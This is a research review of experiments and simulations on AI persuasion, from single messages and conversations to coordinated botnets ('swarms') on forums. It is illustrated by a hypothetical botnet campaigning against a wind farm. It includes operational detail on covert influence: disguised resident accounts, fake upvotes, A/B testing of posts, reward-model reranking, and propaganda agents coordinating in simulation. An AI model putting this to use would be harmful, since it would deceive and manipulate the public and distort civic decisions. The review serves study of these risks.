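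Tailoring a message seems to improve people's opinion of the message more reliably than it changes their opinion of the subject. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in attitudes on controversial US issues and found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

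In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that testing one model with one way of prompting it could not prove that tailoring fails. A later review, *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, judges that more recent findings support AI tailoring more strongly than the early experiments did.

An agent might also have more useful information than a list of traits. If a planning officer has written online that noise is her only concern about wind farms, the agent could address that concern. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Matz and colleagues gave their models this kind of information.

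### AI against human writers

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. Of 112 papers screened, seven met the criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The pooled difference was 0.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), so neither was clearly more persuasive.

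These numbers are Hedges' g values, which express a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation of people's answers. For example, if answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the pooled difference would be about 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8.

The individual results varied widely around this average. The researchers estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments, and the rest is chance. They tested whether the model, the subject, or whether people read a message or had a conversation could explain these differences. No factor made a significant difference on its own. All three appeared to matter when the researchers tested them together, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such a complex analysis.

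The meta-analysis also overlaps with the evidence above because it includes the experiments by Goldstein and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, as well as Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiments. Only seven of its 12 comparisons tested single messages. Two of the seven comparisons measured only how effective people thought the message was, and none used a model newer than GPT-4. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence about single messages from current models.

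In Bai and colleagues' experiments, AI-written messages were about as persuasive as human-written ones, but both had small effects. The human writers were members of the public, although those in the smoking experiment were competing for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. Professional campaigners might have done better. Matching an ordinary writer may be enough for a botnet, because AI can produce thousands of messages in the time a person takes to write one.

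Another paper reports a much larger advantage for AI, but it measured people's guesses about what would persuade someone else. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Three older models, including GPT-3.5, wrote replies to the posts, and paid online workers compared these with human replies that had changed the original poster's mind. In 83% of cases, the workers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. However, the human replies had already done so, while nobody had tested the AI replies on the posters.

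### From the survey to the forum

As in most persuasion experiments, the researchers usually paid people to read. They also removed many people who weren't paying attention. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who failed an initial attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes. The effect on the average person who sees a forum post will therefore be smaller.

Participants may also report the opinion they think the researcher wants. Bai and colleagues cite research that found this to be uncommon in online survey experiments. If it did affect their results, even a small bias could account for much of an effect of 2 or 3 points.

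A survey also removes most of the clues that people use to judge a source. On a forum, users can see that an account is three days old or has posted only about turbines, and other residents can reply that its noise figures are wrong. But a forum could also help an account that passes for a trusted neighbour. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

The timing of the measurements also makes the effects look larger. Participants usually answered within minutes of reading, when the arguments were fresh and nobody had contradicted them. Most of the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot faded within weeks, and there is no obvious reason the effect of a 200-word message would last longer.

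Repetition could make AI propaganda more persuasive than a single message. Goldstein and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of one article, while a propagandist could use AI to show the same people many differently worded articles with the same message. Ten articles won't necessarily have ten times the effect of one, since the people who are easiest to persuade may change their minds after the first. An experiment with a single message can't show how much each additional article would add.

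The largest gap in these experiments is evidence of what people do after reading a message. Of the seven single-message comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues collected, six measured attitudes or opinions of the message and one measured what people intended to do. Matz and colleagues came close to measuring behaviour by asking participants how much they would pay, but participants didn't have to pay it. The wind farm calculation assumed that 2% of the people who change their minds sign the petition, and these experiments don't provide a figure to replace that assumption.

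## Experiments with conversation

Suppose a resident replies to the agent's post, saying that her cousin lives near a wind farm and has never heard it. A scripted bot would ignore her, but an AI agent can ask how far away the cousin lives and explain why some houses get more noise than others. This answers the objection that keeps her from agreeing, which a post written for the whole town may not mention. The exchange may also hold her attention, so she reads arguments she would have skipped in a long post.

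Experiments confirm that a conversation with an AI changes opinions more than a single message does. The reason is less clear, partly because people in a conversation also read much more text.

### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports the largest test. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with a model that argued for it. They had to complete at least two turns (a turn is one message from the participant and one reply) and could complete up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have been paid the same for leaving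 after two turns.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved it by 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

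If these figures carried over to a forum, a post would change each reader's opinion two-thirds as much as a conversation would. The post would then change opinion more in total if it had more than one and a half times as many readers as the agent had conversation partners. Most forum posts have far more readers than repliers, so replying makes most sense where the agent can't get more readers or needs one particular person to agree.

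The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of answering objections. Seven replies usually contain far more than 200 words, and the researchers did not test a written message as long as a whole conversation. Some of the gain may come from the extra arguments.

A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The effect Chen and colleagues found for college tuition faded at a similar rate.

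### What makes an AI more persuasive in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
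| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain from size was modest. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of the training made the difference.

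The researchers then trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect. A better method used a reward model, a second model that scored possible replies by predicting how far each would move the participant's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

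An operator could run a model of that size at home, but building the reward model would be harder, because it was trained on data from tens of thousands of people who stated their opinion before and after a conversation. A botnet on a forum would have data on replies, likes and perhaps the number of signatures, but not on how much each message changed a reader's mind. The operator could instead use a reward model that somebody else had trained.

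Personalisation added less than a point in every version tested. In one version, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, which is more useful than a list of demographic facts. Even this information helped little, perhaps because a model can learn a person's reasons during the conversation. If so, an agent that replies to residents would gain little from collecting data about them first.

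The instructions given to the model mattered more. The researchers compared a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", with prompts for particular techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The model was most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence. Moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to talk about their own experience.

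Models also tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. The researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, though, so a prompt or training method that increased it may also have made models more persuasive in other ways.

### Persuasion against accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of claims, these scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

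When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only about 2 points.

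The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, roughly seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with five or six claims, roughly one of them inaccurate (16%), in an average condition.

The falsehoods are not necessarily what persuades people. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. When the researchers told a large open model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the inaccurate share of its claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science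 News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

False claims also did little to make people suspicious. In their later experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (correlation of 0.05).

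In a private conversation, the participant has nobody else to ask. On a forum, other residents can correct a false noise figure. An agent that posts in public therefore has more reason to be accurate than one that sends private messages, but only if someone checks its claims.

### Voters and conspiracy beliefs

Most of the 707 issues were policies on which few people have a fixed position. Presidential elections are a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates, then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose AI argued for the named candidate with people whose AI argued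 for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures combine pushes in both directions, so a campaign would gain less than this if it were the only one with a chatbot. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris AI, stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points during the conversation. Among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, support for Trump rose by 1.4 points. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect could cancel out.

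The small American effects fit earlier evidence that voters in general elections are hard to persuade. Still, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports in its abstract that the shifts in candidate preference were larger than those typical of video advertisements. They occurred even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a published set of notes on the paper.

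Lin and colleagues also tested whether persuasion depended on facts. In Canada, the AI that argued for Poilievre raised his stated vote by 7.2 points during the conversation, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no detectable difference to the stated vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. The election experiments therefore support the importance of facts less consistently than the UK policy experiments do. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia.

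In the United States, the AI also made people who already supported its candidate more likely to say they would vote. The increase was about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the median participant had started at 100. People who supported the other candidate showed no significant change. The petition experiments showed a similar split between changing minds and prompting action. But Lin and colleagues found no overall increase in Canada, and in Poland they found one for only one of the two candidates. They also did not measure whether people actually voted.

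Conspiracy beliefs are another hard test, since many believers have already heard and rejected the usual counterarguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that a conversation could weaken such beliefs, and they followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that later work by Costello and colleagues (2026) found AI can also convince people to believe conspiracies. The ability to answer a believer's particular evidence seems to work in either direction, so the 2024 result is reassuring only when the person instructing the AI wants people to believe the truth.

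### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early studies mostly compared AI with ordinary online workers. Salvi and colleagues (2025), for example, had GPT-4 debate such workers, sometimes giving it personal data about its opponent. Their study and others suggested that AI could match or beat an untrained person at persuasion, but a botnet also competes with professional campaigners, who might be much more persuasive.

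Hackenburg and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026, with models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and some earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

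| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

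The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the best, a coached debater, was still 4 points below the AI. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

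The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write replies of about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers attribute this to the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This explains most of the pattern, but probably not all of it. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made about 12. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, for example because they chose them better, but the data don't show why.

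The slower AI is a better model of a botnet than the unrestricted one, because an account that posed as a resident and answered every comment with 300 words of statistics would soon look odd. When the AI wrote short, slow replies, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. An agent in disguise may face the same trade-off. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached debate champion, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

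The number of words alone may not explain the benefit of conversation. The slower AI wrote about 350 words (just over six replies at 55 words each), not many more than the 200-word messages in the earlier experiments, but it moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with 6 or 7 for the messages. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different models and issues, and the debaters had picked positions that they expected to argue well.

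### Donations and other actions

The results so far concern what people think or say they will do. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations of real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to one of these canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

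The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, both compared with the neutral conversation. The AI's only strategy was to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

A donation is better evidence than a rating because someone who wants to please the researcher can easily move a slider, but has to give up money to donate. However, the amount was small, and the £1 was a bonus that participants had just received. They also knew the charity, and the researchers handled the payment. A stranger on a forum who asks for £20 has none of these advantages.

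The AI's lead over the canvassers would help an agent that wants money more than one that wants signatures. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the rest of its lead came from larger gifts. An agent that wants signatures would benefit only from persuading more people, because each person can sign a petition only once.

The petition experiments used a more demanding action. Besides giving their name and email address, participants had to go to a separate website and agree to receive emails from the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, and all increased signing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Having people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies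 raised it by 23.7.

An agent collecting signatures against the wind farm may therefore do better to send the wind farm's opponents the link and ask if they have two minutes now than to argue about noise.

AI also seems better at getting people to do what it asks than at getting them to take other actions that fit the same opinion. In the first petition experiment, the AI asked people to sign, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points. Donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by only 4.9% of the bonus. In the Google DeepMind studies, Gemini 3 Pro argued about a policy, and more people agreed to sign a petition than in the group that read cards. But Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in whether participants gave up part of their bonus for a campaign group the researchers had invented. This reading is tentative because the charities and control groups differed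 between the experiments.

The results also varied by subject. In conversations about investment, the model made people more willing to put their own bonus into the plan they had chosen. In conversations about food supplements, it had no significant effect on whether they paid for a trial or asked to consult an adviser. Participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because most of the large experiments used people in the UK, their figures may be wrong for a botnet that targets people in other countries.

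In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. The AI had changed policy opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were not detectably more generous when they received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Fading matters a great deal to an operator who wants to influence an election next year, but much less to an agent that needs a signature, because the agent can provide the link before the conversation ends.

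### From a paid conversation to an online forum

At the rates in the petition experiments, the agent would need between about 2,500 and 3,900 conversations to collect 500 extra signatures. The main difficulty is getting that many conversations without paying people, as the researchers did. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, fewer than one in a hundred people reached got as far as making two statements to a chatbot. At that rate, the agent would have to reach between roughly 290,000 and 440,000 people. Replying to someone on a forum takes less effort than opening a chatbot, so the agent could need to reach far fewer people, but in a town of 30,000 the number would have to be lower by a factor of ten or more.

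The people who do reply may also differ from the participants. Many people who argue about turbines online have already made up their minds, and they may care about winning in front of their neighbours. Someone who could change position without embarrassment in a private conversation would have to do it publicly on a forum, perhaps after weeks of arguing for the other side.

The AI also faced no competition in the experiments. Nobody interrupted to correct it, and no rival persuader spoke to the participant before the final rating. The policy conversations with the expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, with the participant waiting for each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A forum conversation can last two days, with other residents joining in and most people leaving after one reply.

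Hiding the AI's identity is less likely to matter than it may seem. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI that was trying to persuade them, and many still changed their answers. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference when a chatbot claimed to be human. A false identity could still help an agent start a conversation, because many people would reply to a neighbour but not to a chatbot. None of these experiments measured that effect. Researchers have also posted undisclosed AI replies to Reddit users who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

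Other differences could make the effect larger than in the experiments. An agent can return to the same person many times, while most of the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation about an issue. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient knows.

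A public conversation can also influence people who only read it. If the agent answers one resident's objection and 200 others read the exchange, the answer may address an objection that some of them share. The dialogue experiments measured opinions only among participants, so they don't estimate the effect on readers. The effect on each reader could be closer to that of a written message, but there would be far more readers than participants.

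An agent can also choose whom to talk to, whereas researchers assign people at random to measure an average effect. The agent could ignore committed supporters of the wind farm and write only to people who have already complained about it. It might then need fewer conversations than one would estimate from the average.

The agent would have less trouble starting a conversation with a gatekeeper, whose job includes answering questions, and it could respond to each doubt as it came up. But the experiments asked people for an opinion, a signature or a small sum of money, which they could give without breaking a rule or risking their job.

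## Experiments and simulations of many accounts acting together

In most experiments so far, one AI wrote to one reader. If a botnet used its extra accounts only to reach more people, its total effect would be the effect on one reader multiplied by the number of readers. The stronger claim about botnets is that five accounts giving one argument each would persuade a reader more than one account giving all five, because the reader would think five people had reached the same view separately.

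Trusting agreement of that kind is often reasonable. Suppose a resident puts the chance that the turbines will keep people awake at 20%, and suppose people near other wind farms are twice as likely to complain if the noise is real as if it isn't. One complaint should raise the resident's estimate to 33%, and five complaints from unconnected people should raise it to 89%. If one operator wrote all five, they should count as no more than one complaint, and the estimate should be at most 33%. A botnet that hides the connection between its accounts can raise the estimate to 89% instead.

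### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues call this false impression of agreement "synthetic consensus". Their article in *Science* is a policy paper, so it argues from other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
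3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies;
4. operate with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

On the town forum, one account might be a retired nurse who worries about sleep and another a farmer who worries about access roads. They might post at different hours and disagree about parking. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to like their own posts and to plant the same story in separate communities, so that people with little else in common seem to agree. They argue that people then update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence.

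They also expect swarms to improve their messages by constant testing. A swarm could show different versions of a post to different people, spread the version that gets the best response and repeat this, perhaps millions of times. But each test needs many readers. Suppose one in 1,000 readers signs after seeing one version of the wind farm post, and two in 1,000 sign after seeing another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the botnet would have to show each version to about 23,500 people. That is 47,000 people in total, more than a town of 30,000 can supply. Tests based on likes need fewer readers because likes are more common. If 2% of readers like one version and 3% like the other, about 3,800 readers for each would be enough. But likes may be a poor guide to which version changes minds.

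Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified outlets. They expect AI to remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run campaigns such as Russia's on Twitter in 2016. That will help an operator only if cost and speed were the main obstacles, and given the objection about attention, they may not have been.

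### Evidence from people

A botnet can vote on posts as well as write them. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of fake votes on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers manipulated the comments' ratings at random, so they could compare how readers judged similar comments that started with different ratings.

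A fake positive vote on a comment made readers 32% more likely to rate it positively, and it raised final ratings by 25%. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 readers would have voted for a comment anyway, about 66 would after the fake vote. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. A botnet might therefore gain more by voting for its own posts than by voting against other users' posts.

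This is unusually good evidence because it comes from people using a real site in the ordinary way. But Muchnik and colleagues measured votes on comments, and a reader can vote for a comment without changing any opinion about its subject. Part of the effect also came from more people voting. The result bears most directly on how many people see a post. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, points out that earlier ratings influence later ones, so later ratings depend on how the voting began. A few early votes could therefore bring a post many more readers on a forum that puts highly rated posts at the top.

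Research on conventions may indicate how many accounts a botnet needs. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to groups of about 20 and paid them for agreeing on a name for a pictured object. Once a group had settled on a name, some members who were working for the researchers, called confederates, pushed for a different one. The researchers varied the share of confederates and found that when it reached a critical size, the confederates consistently overturned the established name.

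*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, published by Atlas of Science, reports a critical size of about 25% of the group, much lower than the 51% that classical stability analysis suggests. If the same threshold applied to a forum with 200 active human members, a botnet would need 67 accounts to make up a quarter of the total.

However, there is little reason to expect the same threshold. Participants earned money by using the same name as other people, so they gained by switching once enough others had. A resident who thinks the turbines are harmless earns nothing by agreeing with the forum. The result is more relevant to customs, such as which hashtag people use or whether they think it acceptable to insult the council.

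In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing what extra accounts add. In their experiment, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Every group heard the same scripted arguments, and only the number of agents presenting them changed. GPT-4 added short replies to what participants wrote.

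On a six-point scale, participants moved 0.51 points towards the view of three agents that disagreed with them, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent that disagreed. The difference equals about 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but it is very uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 23 points.

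Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one agent did, although participants felt more pressure to agree with them. In answers to an open question, one participant reported this pressure with one agent, four with three agents and six with five. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed too hard and made some people resist. This explanation is plausible, but they had not predicted the result and did not test the explanation.

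The evidence that three agents change opinions more than one does is weak. Song and colleagues tested for a difference in four overlapping sets of data: one for each of the two topics, one for agents who agreed and one for agents who disagreed. Two of the four tests were significant, but neither would remain so after a strict correction for running four tests. On the topic of self-driving cars, the number of agents made almost no difference.

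The experiment may also have left out the main advantage of a disguised botnet, because participants knew that all the agents were AI. They felt more pressure to fit in with a larger group, but they did not treat its agreement as better evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as products of the same system, so a second agent only repeats the first. Residents who mistook five accounts for five neighbours might give their agreement much more weight. The pressure to fit in could be weaker on a forum, though, because someone who reads without posting can disagree unnoticed. In the experiment, a host agent pointed out that the other agents agreed, which made one participant feel like "the odd one out".

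### A simulated campaign, step by step

Experiments on this scale can't show what happens when hundreds of accounts try to influence a community for months. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) call large real-world tests ethically and logistically impractical, and they simulate the community instead. In many such simulations, language models play both the botnet and the people it targets.

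A study from the University of Southern California by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, is a clear example. It works as follows:

1. The researchers create 50 accounts on an imitation of X, all run by the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten are propaganda agents with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they know. The other 40 play ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these lean towards the campaign's message and half against it.
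2. In each round, the program shows every agent up to 100 posts. Half come from accounts the agent follows, and the program picks the rest at random from other accounts.
3. Agents can post, comment, re-share, like, follow or stay silent. A random draw helps determine the action, and the language model writes any text.
4. Once all the agents have acted, the program updates who follows whom and counts the reactions to each post. Agents can take these reactions into account in the next round.
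5. After 50 rounds, the researchers measure how closely the propaganda agents worked together and how far their posts and hashtag spread.

Orlando and colleagues compared three levels of coordination among propaganda agents. At the lowest level, the agents knew only their goal. At the middle level, they also knew which accounts were on their side. At the highest level, they reviewed their results every five rounds and each made three recommendations, which another agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times.

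| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of propaganda agents' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per propaganda post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per propaganda post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

When the propaganda agents shared a plan, ordinary agents re-shared propaganda posts about 59% more often than when the propaganda agents knew only their goal. Ordinary agents didn't comment more, and the mix of accounts that responded hardly changed. Among ordinary agents who leaned towards the campaign, over 80% used the hashtag after seeing at most ten propaganda posts that contained it. Those on the other side needed to see more. The hashtag percentages are less certain than they look in the table, because the figure for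 when propaganda agents knew only their goal varied widely between the three runs (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points).

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents who merely knew their teammates coordinated almost as well as those with a shared plan. They say this coordination arose without explicit guidelines, but their appendix says the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions for coordination. The agents may have been following those instructions rather than working out from a list of names that they should help one another. The researchers acknowledge that, with just ten propaganda agents, most possible links between them already existed once they knew their teammates, so a shared plan could add few more.

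The simulation shows that a freely available model can run a campaign without a person directing each post. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that this was "already technically possible". According to the newspaper, a person still has to set the goal and assemble the team. Luceri also warned that such campaigns could change beliefs, but the study measured hashtags, comments and re-shares. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign.

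### Infiltration and relayed messages

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019), from Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University, uses a simulation to test how a botnet's position in a social network affects what people see. The group varies how far bots have infiltrated the human network, how deceptive their content is and whether they target influential users. They then measure the average quality and the diversity of the posts in circulation, and how well the network favours better posts over worse ones.

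More infiltration and more deception both lowered average quality. At high levels of infiltration, deception made little difference because quality was already low. Diversity and the network's ability to favour better posts fell sharply once infiltration passed about 1%. Infiltration measures connections between bots and human accounts, so a platform where fewer than 1% of accounts are bots isn't necessarily safe.

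For the wind farm botnet, the model suggests that getting residents to follow its accounts may matter more than making each post more deceptive. This supports the concern about accounts that spend months gaining acceptance as neighbours. But the model only covers which posts circulate and doesn't estimate how many people change their minds after reading them.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce, uses a measure closer to opinion. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every simulated reader a seven-point question about a policy. They scored the reader's position from 0 to 1, using the probability the language model assigned to each answer. They ran 4,400 simulations with four models from OpenAI and Google, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 accounts, with connections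 copied from Twitter.

In some simulations, one persuader argued for the policy. In those that used GPT-4o, 53.4% of simulated readers moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's side and ended up on it. In other simulations, a second persuader argued against the policy, and readers' average positions ended much closer to the answer the model gives without any persuasion. If people behaved similarly, a botnet would achieve much less on a forum where someone argued back.

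The researchers also examined what happened when ordinary agents relayed a persuader's position. In runs with two persuaders, about 50 direct exposures to one of them were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 on the scale. The association was much smaller for relayed messages. For the persuader who opposed the policy, they were associated with a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over a whole run. For the one who supported it, the association was statistically significant in only two of the four models.

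With only one persuader, by contrast, readers generally moved towards it, but the number of exposures barely predicted how far they moved, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed. The researchers also set readers' starting opinions by their position in the network, so readers close to a persuader tended to agree with it already. They treat the links between exposure and opinion as associations, which may not be causal.

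### Why simulated readers are weak evidence about people

In the simulations by Orlando and colleagues and the belief-cascade researchers, language models play the people being persuaded. Changing sides has no personal or social consequences for a model playing a resident. The model responds to a prompt that describes a person, and its response can depend as much on its training as on that description. When two persuaders competed in the belief-cascade simulations, the simulated readers' views settled near the model's default answer. A simulated botnet's success or failure could therefore depend on which model the researchers chose to play the public.

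*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026), which simulated an election between two candidates, illustrates the problem. Each of the 16 simulated voters had scores for personality and for six political subjects, such as economic policy and immigration. These backgrounds seemed to have little or no effect on how the agents voted, although 11 simulations were too few to be sure. In a real election, existing political views are among the main things a persuader has to overcome. The agents also became preoccupied with ink and collectively demanded written proof, a campaign issue that no one had planned.

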